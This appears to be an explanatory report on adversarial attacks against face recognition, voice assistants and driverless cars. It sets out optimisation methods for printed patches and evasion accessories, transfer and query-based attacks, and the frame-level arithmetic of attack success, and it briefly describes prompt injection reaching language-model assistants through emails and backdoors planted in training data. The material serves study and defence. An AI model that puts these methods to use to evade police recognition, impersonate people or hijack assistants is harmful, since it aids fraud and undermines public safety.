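# How face recognition, voice assistants and self-driving cars can be attacked

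## The systems in daily use and the points an attacker can reach

Face recognition software compares faces for police forces, phones and banks. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri follow spoken orders, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. These products all depend on deep neural networks, programs that pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic to reach an output. Engineers fit a network's numerical settings, called weights, to large numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

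*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports a best accuracy above 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether a program can tell that two photographs show the same person. That figure is for photographs that nobody had tampered with. Neural networks also make mistakes that a person would not, and someone who studies those mistakes can cause them. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer.

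An attacker who has an image file can change its pixels one by one, but a person walking past a police camera has to work through the sensor. Physical attacks of this kind use objects, light, sound or radio waves. They are harder to carry out because distance, angle, weather and background noise all change the signal before it reaches the network.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can influence it. These include the sensor, the link that carries its data, the stored photographs or voice samples used for comparison, the data used to train the network, and the people who act on the system's output. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on machines that sense and act in the physical world, and argues that the attack surface grows with a machine's abilities. By its account, an attacker can reach a face-recognition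 door lock only through what its camera picks up, whereas a car that plans its own route exposes its planning as well. The general point is sound, but a door lock can also be attacked through its database of permitted faces, which an insider can edit, and its camera feed, which someone can intercept. The same survey describes an attack on object detectors that takes over camera data before the operating system processes it.

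The three kinds of system differ greatly in size, but all process signals through the same stages. A sensor turns light, sound or reflected pulses into numbers. Preprocessing trims and cleans those numbers and puts them in the format the neural network needs. The network converts them into a more useful form, such as a line of text or a set of objects with positions. A decision rule, often just a comparison with a fixed threshold, turns that output into a choice, which triggers an action such as sending an alert, unlocking a door or braking. Each stage usually has little more than the previous stage's output to work from, so an early error affects the later stages unless one of them catches it.

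### A face at a police camera and at a phone

The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes a police van with a camera on its roof, parked in a shopping street beside signs announcing live facial recognition. A computer checks every passer-by against a watchlist of specific people wanted by the police or the courts.

The camera supplies video frames, each a grid of brightness and colour values. A face detector takes a frame and returns a box around every face in it. The next step, alignment, finds landmarks in each box, such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then rotates and scales the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors. Some systems then even out the lighting, or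 generate a frontal view from a face turned sideways.

The recognition network takes the prepared picture and returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, written for the public, describes this as taking measurements such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline. But nobody chooses the measurements in a modern network. Training produces whatever numbers best separate one person from another, and few of them correspond to anything a person could name. This matters for security because a pattern that looks like decoration to an officer can still change those numbers a lot.

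In the last step, the system scores the similarity between the new embedding and each embedding on the watchlist. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. If the best score exceeds the match threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Otherwise, the software blurs the face and deletes the biometric data.

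Searching a whole list like this is called one-to-many recognition. A phone uses one-to-one recognition, comparing the face in front of it with a stored record of its owner. Many phones add liveness detection, which checks that a live person is in front of the sensor, to prevent someone from using a photograph. No one reviews the result, and a score above the threshold opens the phone or approves the payment. Banks that open accounts remotely also use one-to-one recognition, comparing a selfie or short video with the photograph in a passport or driving licence. The applicant supplies the camera, so a fraudster who controls the device can try video injection, which means feeding false video into the software in place of the camera's signal.

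The police officer who reviews a possible match is a safeguard, but an inconsistent one. Britain's police inspectorate examined face recognition searches of recorded images in 2026, and Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises its findings. Investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds of the users in a Home Office survey could not recall any training on the subject in the past year.

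### A spoken order

When someone in a kitchen tells a voice assistant to unlock the back door, its microphones turn the changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers, typically 16,000 a second. Preprocessing combines the signals from the microphones, reduces background noise and converts the sound into a chart of how much energy each frequency carries over time. A small network on the device repeatedly checks the latest second or so of this chart and scores how well it matches the wake word, the phrase that makes the assistant start listening for a command. If the score is below a threshold, the rest of the system stays idle. An attacker who wants to give commands must therefore trigger this network or wait until a user has woken the device.

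Speech recognition then converts the audio to text, and interpretation converts the text to an instruction that software can execute. In the older design, a classifier picks one of a fixed set of intents, here "unlock", and fills in the missing detail, here "back door". The assistant's software sends the command to the lock and plays a spoken confirmation.

Some assistants also run speaker verification, which checks who is speaking. It works much like a phone's face check, but uses an embedding of the voice instead of the face. Many orders go through without this check, because manufacturers built household speakers for anyone in the room to use.

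Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have changed the interpretation stage. Such a model can take the transcript together with other material, such as the user's calendar or a web page, and return both a reply and a series of commands to other software. The model receives its input as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between the user's order and a sentence in somebody else's calendar invitation. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text or speech in the input that the model follows although its user did not ask for it. An attacker may therefore be able to reach a smart speaker by email without ever being within earshot of it.

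### A car at a junction

A driverless car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic while a cyclist approaches. Its perception software takes in camera images, radar returns and points from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software combines this data into one estimate of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion. The estimate includes a list of objects with their types, positions and sizes, the state of the traffic light and the layout of the lanes.

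Tracking links the lists from successive moments. It matches the cyclist in this frame to the cyclist 60 centimetres further back in the frame from a tenth of a second ago, which gives her a speed of six metres a second. Prediction uses these tracks to estimate likely paths for the next few seconds, such as the cyclist riding straight on or slowing down. Planning then chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, and control turns that plan into steering angles, throttle and braking. The loop repeats many times a second. Some developers now merge several of these stages into a single network, which removes the intermediate outputs but still relies on the same sensors.

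Processing many frames gives the car some protection. If perception misses the cyclist in one frame, tracking normally estimates her position from her last known course. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended error, can therefore look much more alarming when researchers count it per frame than when they count it for the whole car. Attackers can also target tracking itself. Li and colleagues describe "tracker hijacking", in which altering a few scattered frames causes a long-lasting tracking failure.

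An attacker can exploit weaknesses in a car's planning without altering its input. A car that stops for obstacles will also stop for one placed deliberately in its way. In autumn 2026, according to the police account in Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, a man in Denver obstructed driverless taxis with his Toyota and traffic cones and pelted them with eggs.

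### How widely people use them

London has some of the most complete public figures on live face recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and that its deployments led to 962 arrests. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts for the same period. Ten people set off false alerts. The force reports this as a false alert rate of 0.0003% of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is about 0.5%, which is still low.

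Neither rate counts missed alerts, which the College of Policing defines as cases where a person on the watchlist passes through the zone and no alert follows. An attacker who evades the camera causes a missed alert, so the figures for arrests and false alerts don't measure how often evasion succeeds.

Later totals are larger and less consistent. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, while Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* cites police figures of 4.2 million faces and over 1,100 arrests for the previous year. The two may cover different periods. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that by late 2026 the force had counted more than 3,000 arrests since 2024. There is no national total for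 comparison because the government keeps no central record of such arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

The number of alerts and arrests from live face recognition varies widely from place to place. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned over 470,000 passers-by in six months and led to more than 170 arrests and one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. That is about 36 arrests per 100,000 faces. Police in Essex made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans over 2024 and 2025, about five per 100,000, according to Guardian figures cited in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 people at London railway stations and got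 one alert, which was false. A trial in Western Australia with the same algorithm, made by the Japanese company NEC, produced 209 alerts from some 900,000 faces. The algorithm can hardly explain a gap of that size. The watchlist, the site and the settings probably do, and the people who run the system control all three.

Besides using live cameras, the Metropolitan Police compare faces from security cameras, mobile phones and pictures sent in by the public with custody photographs. Law enforcement bodies across Britain make more than 300,000 of these retrospective search requests a year, according to Biometric Update. In a six-month trial, 100 London officers are using the newest form of police face recognition, which lets them photograph a person with a police phone and search the custody database on the spot.

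There is less public data on face recognition on phones, because the handset itself usually makes the comparison. India's identity authority, which lets people prove who they are remotely through a phone camera, recorded well over 100 million face authentications a month in mid-2025.

Figures for voice assistants come from their makers, who more often count devices than people. Amazon said in February 2025 that more than 600 million Alexa devices were in use, and at the same event it announced Alexa+, a version built on large language models. Google began replacing its older Assistant on home speakers with its Gemini model in October 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for a new generation of Apple's models, including those behind Siri. The change in the interpretation stage has reached all three of the best-known assistants, though not every device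 in people's homes.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, made up of 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) used the round figure of 270 million in a post of 24 September. Stumpf, writing in December, repeats "more than 270 million" and adds that the cars cover another 4 million miles a week. At that rate the total would have been nearer 360 million by December, so Stumpf's total is almost certainly the June figure. The headline of Miller (2026), *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, gives an indication of the fleet's size.

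Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison uses crash reports that the company must file with the American road safety regulator, and it covers ordinary traffic. Mileage is weak evidence of how the cars would fare against someone trying to mislead them.

### What attackers want and what they have to work with

Someone who attacks a face matcher usually wants to be accepted as someone else (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised (evasion). Evasion is usually easier because it only has to push the similarity score below the threshold, while impersonation has to produce a match with one particular person. (Kilany and Mahfouz call evasion "obfuscation" and use "evasion" for any attack on a finished model.) The counterparts in a car are a hiding attack, which makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing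 attack, which makes it report one that is not there. Other attackers want only disruption, such as a stalled taxi or a flood of false alerts. Still others poison the training data long before the system goes into service, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.

Which of these aims an attacker can achieve depends on their access. A remote attacker can email a voice assistant's owner or submit a fake video to a bank from another country. A nearby attacker has to be in view of the camera, in range of the microphone or beside the road, and runs some risk of arrest. An insider may not need an adversarial example. NIST's *Technical guidance document framework implementing passive live facial recognition* (2024) guides installers through camera placement, the network, the software configuration, the decision threshold and the watchlist. Anyone with the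 authority to set these can deliberately set them badly, and deleting a name from the watchlist is a far more reliable way to avoid recognition than wearing glasses designed to fool the system.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which changes to the input will shift the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the network's outputs or behaviour. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box conditions often hold in practice, because makers seldom publish their models. Attackers who cannot inspect a network usually prepare the attack on a surrogate model, which is a network they own. The attack then has to transfer, meaning that it must also succeed on the target network. Kilany and Mahfouz also list the semi-white-box attack, in which the attacker needs the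 target model only while training a second network to produce adversarial examples.

Research mostly assumes a well-informed attacker. A table in the survey by Li and colleagues lists 29 attacks on camera-based perception, and 20 of them are white-box. Only six are both black-box and physical, the conditions an outsider attacking a commercial product would face, and three of those six were tested in a driving simulator or a game engine. High success rates in this literature are often for attackers who already had the model's weights.

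An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a method that works once in a hundred tries, five attempts give about a 5% chance and a hundred attempts about 63%. Apple's phones demand the passcode after five failed face matches, which keeps the chance near the lower figure. The formula somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again for the same reason. A smart speaker allows more practice, because anyone can buy the same model and test attacks at home for months. A wanted person gets one pass at a police camera, and the only feedback is whether anyone stops them. A car goes by in seconds, but its cameras take many frames in that time, and the attacker needs the system to misread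 enough of them in a row.

The table sets the entry points of each system against what an attacker would gain there.

| System | Entry point | Access | What the attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Pattern, covering or make-up on the face | Nearby | A wanted person passes without an alert |
| Police face recognition | Watchlist, photographs, threshold | Insider | A wanted person drops out of the search, or an innocent one enters it |
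| Phone face check | Photograph, mask or worn pattern in front of the camera | Nearby, with the phone in hand | Access to the phone's contents and payments |
| Remote identity check | Video feed from the applicant's own device | Remote | An account in another person's name |
| Voice assistant | Sound at the microphone, including sound people do not notice | Nearby, or through a loudspeaker in the room | Purchases, calls, control of locks and appliances |
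| Voice assistant | Copy of the user's voice | Nearby, or remote by telephone | Services that speaker verification protects |
| Voice assistant with a language model | Emails, invitations and web pages that the model processes | Remote | Private data, or commands to devices in the home |
| Driverless car | Signs, road markings and objects in view of the cameras | Nearby | A missed sign, a wrong lane, needless braking |
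| Driverless car | Laser pulses or radio waves aimed at LiDAR or radar | Nearby | A phantom obstacle, or a real one that disappears |
| Driverless car | Cones, vehicles or people in its path | Nearby | A stationary car, and sometimes a trapped passenger |
| All three | Training data or the model file | Insider, or a remote supplier of data or models | A backdoor that works whenever the trigger appears |

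## How a physical adversarial example is made

An attack that uses a pattern or a sound usually begins with a calculation on the attacker's computer. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into four steps: computing the pattern as a file, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and the attack itself, when the network processes what the sensor captured. Problems during manufacturing or capture can make the attack fail.

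### Small changes that add up

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The same altered photograph often fooled other networks, even ones with a different design or different training pictures, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

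Their explanation starts with the simplest kind of model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives it 10,000 inputs, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants a higher score makes each pixel 0.01 brighter where its weight is positive and 0.01 darker where it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score on average, so 10,000 of them add 1. A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, so few people would notice it, but it raises any score that was less than 1 below the decision threshold to above it.

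The effect depends on coordinating the changes across pixels. If the attacker moved each pixel by the same amount in a random direction, the gains and losses would mostly cancel. With every weight at 0.01 or −0.01, the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as with coordinated changes. This is why a network can cope with a grainy photograph and fail on an adversarial one that looks cleaner. In general, coordinated changes move the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m the average size of the weights and n the number of inputs. An attacker can therefore move the score further in a larger picture without changing any single pixel more.

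Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the full range, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. They also changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, gave for one picture by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

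Deep networks are not linear, though, and researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way as linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false, because the original and altered inputs lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random one. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, report no consensus in the field and list too little training data and reliance on fragile features of that data as other possible explanations. The method that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear explanation works on deep networks anyway, so an attacker can use it without knowing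 which explanation is right.

### The optimisation problem

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The task is to find the change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with no element of d larger than ε

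Here x is the original input, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, as in impersonation, instead minimises the loss for that answer. The limit ε keeps the change inconspicuous. Some versions limit the overall distance between the original and altered images, or the number of pixels that differ. An adversarial patch is a printed or worn pattern confined to one area, within which the attacker may change anything.

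An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker raises the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Later methods take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

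*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that a larger ε makes an attack more successful but the change more visible. This is only loosely true for the one-step method. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for values of ε from 2 to 32 on the 255-step brightness scale.

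### What printing and playback destroy

So far the attacker has fed a file straight into the network. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) treats these methods as the basis of physical attacks. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how much of an attack's effect remains after the image is printed and photographed. They printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, an image network whose weights they had.

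With the one-step method and a limit of 16 brightness steps, the network classified 36% of the altered pictures correctly, both as files and as photographs of printouts. A many-step method that aimed for the least likely label cut accuracy to 1% on files. On photographs of printouts, accuracy was 60%, close to the 71% for unaltered pictures in the same test. Kurakin and colleagues use the term destruction rate for the share of successful alterations that stop working after a process such as printing and photographing. It was 12.5% for the one-step method and 72% for the many-step one. Each figure is based on only about a hundred pictures, but the one-step method had the lowest destruction rate at every size of change they tried.

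This is probably because the more refined patterns depend on exact differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur mixes a pixel that should be brighter with one that should be darker, and their contributions to the score cancel. Separate tests on image files fit this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast, which leaves the pattern intact, undid less than 20% of the alterations, whichever method was used to make them. Blur, noise and image compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of those made by many-step methods.

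Playing a sound aloud distorts it in a similar way. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and the walls of a room add echoes. A waveform that an attacker tuned sample by sample therefore changes shape before it reaches the microphone.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested under conditions that made the attack easier than it would be against a camera on a moving car. They pointed the phone almost straight at the page, in normal indoor light, and codes in the page's corners let software straighten and crop each picture.

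### Averaging over the conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built these disturbances into the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a change that works well on average across many random conditions:

maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x + d)), y)

Each t is a random set of conditions, such as camera angle, distance, light level and sensor noise. For a sound, t would be room echo and background noise. At every step, the attacker's software draws a new batch of conditions, simulates the altered object under each, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. A pattern that works from only one angle does poorly on average, so the search moves towards patterns that work from many.

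To test the method, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle coloured so that Inception v3 would classify it as a rifle, and a baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong object in 16% and correctly in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59%, as another wrong object in 31% and correctly in 10%. These results challenged sceptics such as Lu and colleagues, who published *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles* in 2017. They did not refute the sceptics' position on cars, because the experiment used two small objects and a single network whose weights the attackers knew.

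The method generally has to make a larger change to cover a wider range of conditions, and it guarantees nothing outside the range the attacker sampled. *PHANTOM* (2025) credits the method with laying the foundation for physical attacks, but *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still describes keeping a patch effective in realistic surroundings as "non-trivial". The second paper also notes that object detectors, which have to locate things as well as name them, are harder to attack than networks that give one label to a whole picture.

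### Patches that a printer can reproduce

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) averaged over backgrounds and positions as well, so that the attacker does not need to know the scene. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well. Brown and colleagues suggest that a network which must choose one label for a whole picture learns to base it on the most conspicuous item, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

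A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and a camera may not capture sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. Guesmi and colleagues describe a penalty for each problem. The non-printability score, N, takes every colour in the pattern, measures its distance from the nearest colour that the printer can produce, and adds up the distances. Total variation, V, measures roughness. It adds up √(a² + b²) over all pixels, where a and b are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. The full problem becomes:

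maximise [the average over t of L(f(t(x + d)), y)] − αN − βV

α and β set the weight of each penalty. Sharif and colleagues, who made eyeglass frames that fool a face matcher, used a map of the printer's colours to correct for its colour errors. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, which makes a fixed map unreliable. They treated colour error as one more random condition to average over.

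The finished pattern is often conspicuous. Wei and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers and concluded that attackers want their attacks to be effective, stealthy and robust, but that existing methods usually compromise between the three. Brown and colleagues doubt that stealth always matters, because many systems run without anyone checking each input and a passer-by may mistake the pattern for art.

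*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that nearly invisible changes to an image can survive printing. The method includes the effects of the printer and camera in the optimisation. In many cases it cut the network's accuracy to zero with changes of no more than 16 brightness steps. The physical test covered six images and 113 photographs, and used markers to straighten the pictures. It shows that an attacker can compensate for the effects of printing, but provides little evidence about whether the attack would work on a street.

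### Attacking a network from the outside

An attacker without the target model's weights can solve the problem on a surrogate model and hope that the result also works on the target. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), such transfer is possible even between networks with very different designs, provided they perform the same task. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and add that success depends on how similar the boundaries between answers are in the two networks.

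To use transfer, the attacker first collects data, finds or trains a surrogate and computes the attack on it. This preparation doesn't involve the target, so the target's maker can't detect it and the attacker gets no feedback before the attempt. Preparing the attack on several surrogates at once makes it more likely to work, because a pattern that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

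Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four networks and tested it digitally on a fifth, where it was much better than a picture of a real toaster at making the network report a toaster. When they showed a printed patch to Demitasse, another developer's image recognition app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not optimised the colours for printing. Guesmi and colleagues describe a stronger result by Liu and colleagues, who designed a patch for automatic checkouts and photographed it on goods from several angles and distances. It cut recognition accuracy by 43.75% on JD and 40% on Taobao, two Chinese shopping platforms. These figures include any wrong answer, which is easier to cause than a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

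The attacker can instead experiment on the target itself. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can change the input slightly and note how the score changes to estimate the gradient. Doing this one value at a time is slow, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values and a single estimate needs at least one query for each. Newer methods need fewer queries because they change many pixels at once in random combinations. If the system returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired answer and move it gradually towards the innocent-looking original, checking at each step that the system still gives that answer.

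Suya and colleagues note that queries are limited in practice by rate caps, cost, and the suspicion that a long series may arouse. They also note that a face recognition service may reveal only "match" or "mismatch". In a physical attack, each query may also require a new print or another walk past the camera.

Makers limit transfer mainly by keeping the weights, training data and preprocessing secret. They can also replace the model in an update. But secrecy does not prevent queries. Suya and colleagues note that someone with an encrypted model on their own hardware can query it without limit. Hybrid attacks need less access because they use a modest number of queries to make the surrogate more like the target.

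Published comparisons of attack methods deserve some suspicion. In several cases a new method beat an older one only because its inventors gave it more information, and Suya and colleagues showed that the lead could disappear when both methods had the same information. Most of the research also tests attacks on digital files rather than physical objects. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 classical attack methods and marks two as physical, one of them expectation over transformation. Its table was meant to collect digital methods, so it exaggerates the imbalance, but Guesmi and colleagues, who reviewed 94 physical attacks, also find that researchers concentrate on digital ones.

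### One frame and a whole encounter

An attack's success rate over a whole encounter can be much lower or higher than its rate per frame, depending on how many frames it has to succeed in. Suppose a pattern hides an object from a detector in 90% of frames, and the camera takes 20 frames as it passes. If the frames are independent, the chance that the object stays hidden in all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack, which makes the detector report a phantom object, may need to succeed only once. If it works in 10% of frames, the chance of at least one phantom in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For an even chance of success over 20 frames, a hiding attack needs a per-frame success rate of about 96.6%, and an appearing attack needs about 3.4%.

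Making a network give a specific wrong answer is harder than making it fail to recognise an object. Athalye and colleagues printed a baseball that a network failed to recognise in 90% of photographs and a turtle that it failed to recognise in 98%. At those rates, the baseball would go unrecognised in all of 20 independent views about 12% of the time, and the turtle about 67%. The network classified the turtle as a "rifle" in 82% of photographs, so an attacker who needed that answer in all 20 views would succeed about 2% of the time.

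Real frames are correlated. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same angle, distance and light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, the chances would return to 90% for hiding and 10% for appearing. If they behaved like four groups of five identical frames, hiding would succeed about 66% of the time and appearing about 34%. Correlation therefore makes hiding easier, because it has to work in every frame, and makes appearing harder, because it needs only one.

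Many systems wait for confirmation before they act. Suppose a car reacts only to an object that it detects in three consecutive frames. If the frames are independent, a phantom that appears in 10% of them triggers a reaction in about 1.6% of encounters, compared with 88% when one frame is enough. The same rule helps an attack that hides a real object. If the detector finds the object in only 10% of frames, the car fails to confirm it in about 98% of encounters. Under this rule, correlation between frames makes a phantom more likely to be confirmed, because its appearances come in runs, and its chance rises to 10% if all the frames agree. A hiding attack, however, has to work from the moment the object comes into range, because tracking can retain a confirmed object through several missed frames.

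## Fooling a face matcher with worn or printed patterns

A face matcher reduces each comparison to a single score, and the attacker's pattern has to push that score across the match threshold. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is:

s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here n is the number of values in each embedding, often 128 or 512, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two embeddings when drawn as arrows. Two good photographs of the same person should score well above photographs of two strangers. Strangers usually score near 0, because most pairs of directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles.

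### Thresholds and the size of the search

Suppose a system declares a match at any similarity score of 0.40 or more. An impostor whose face scores 0.15 against the victim's photograph must raise that score by 0.25. A wanted person who scores 0.70 against her own photograph must lower it by more than 0.30. Evasion is still usually easier, even though it takes a larger change in this example. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.60, the impostor must gain 0.45, while the wanted person must lose just over 0.10. Raising the threshold therefore makes a phone harder to break into but also makes a watchlist easier to evade.

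Operators choose the threshold score by weighing two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The European border agency Frontex recommends a false match rate of one in 1,000 or lower, according to *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022). For ArcFace, a widely used open model, *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) cites thresholds of 0.328 for a false match rate of one in ten and 0.823 for one in 1,000. A pattern that works at one site can therefore fail at another that runs the same software with a higher threshold.

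One-to-many search needs a stricter threshold than one-to-one verification because it makes more comparisons. If each comparison has a false match rate f, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match against N people is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. If f is one in a million and N is 10,000, that chance is about 1%. A camera that scanned 10,000 passers-by a day against such a list would produce about 100 false matches a day. London's police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces. With a watchlist of 10,000, that would be about one false match in three billion comparisons.

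NIST, the American standards institute, publishes the best-known accuracy tests for face recognition. In 2018 it reported that the most accurate algorithms could search a gallery of 12 million people with an error rate below 0.2% if the portraits were of good quality. The figure is now old, and the people in the portraits were not trying to fool the software.

### Glasses, hats and foreheads

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured patterns on photo paper and fixed them to ordinary eyeglass frames. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two research networks whose weights they had. One network chose among ten people and the other among 143, and both gave a probability for each name instead of comparing embeddings. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows.

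Evasion succeeded in five of the six pairings of wearer and network, with the network giving the wrong name in at least 97% of pictures. In the sixth, normal-sized frames failed in every picture, but larger ones succeeded in 80%. Sharif and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to associate glasses with that wearer, who was the only person wearing them in its training data.

Impersonation was much less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as one assigned person on each network, and the six success rates were 100%, 100%, 88%, 88%, 16% and 16%. When the researchers also required the network to be reasonably confident, as an operator would, two of the rates stayed at 100% and the others fell to 75%, 48%, 0% and 0%. A network that has to pick one of ten names is also an easier target than a phone, which can reject everyone but its owner.

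The same researchers tested Face++, a commercial recognition service, but only with image files, so it is unknown whether printed glasses would have worked. They had it learn the faces of ten people, then edited coloured glasses into photographs and adjusted the colours using the confidence scores the service returned. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to design the frames, and reported that these were more robust and less conspicuous than the earlier ones.

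Komkov and Petiushko put the pattern on a paper sticker and stuck it to a hat. Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore their own version in tests against ArcFace, a face recognition network whose weights the researchers had. For eight of the ten, the sticker cut the similarity score between the wearer and their photograph by more than 0.5. Only one wearer scored above 0.2, so at least nine would have escaped recognition even at the loosest threshold the researchers cite. When four of the wearers tilted their heads or changed the lighting, their scores rose but the attack still worked. The attack was weaker against other open networks, and it required a hat pulled down to the eyes.

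An attacker does not need the network's weights if the network reports its scores. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used the scores from thousands of queries to ArcFace to design a grey forehead patch. Ten people wore printed copies and walked towards a camera for a minute at a time. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

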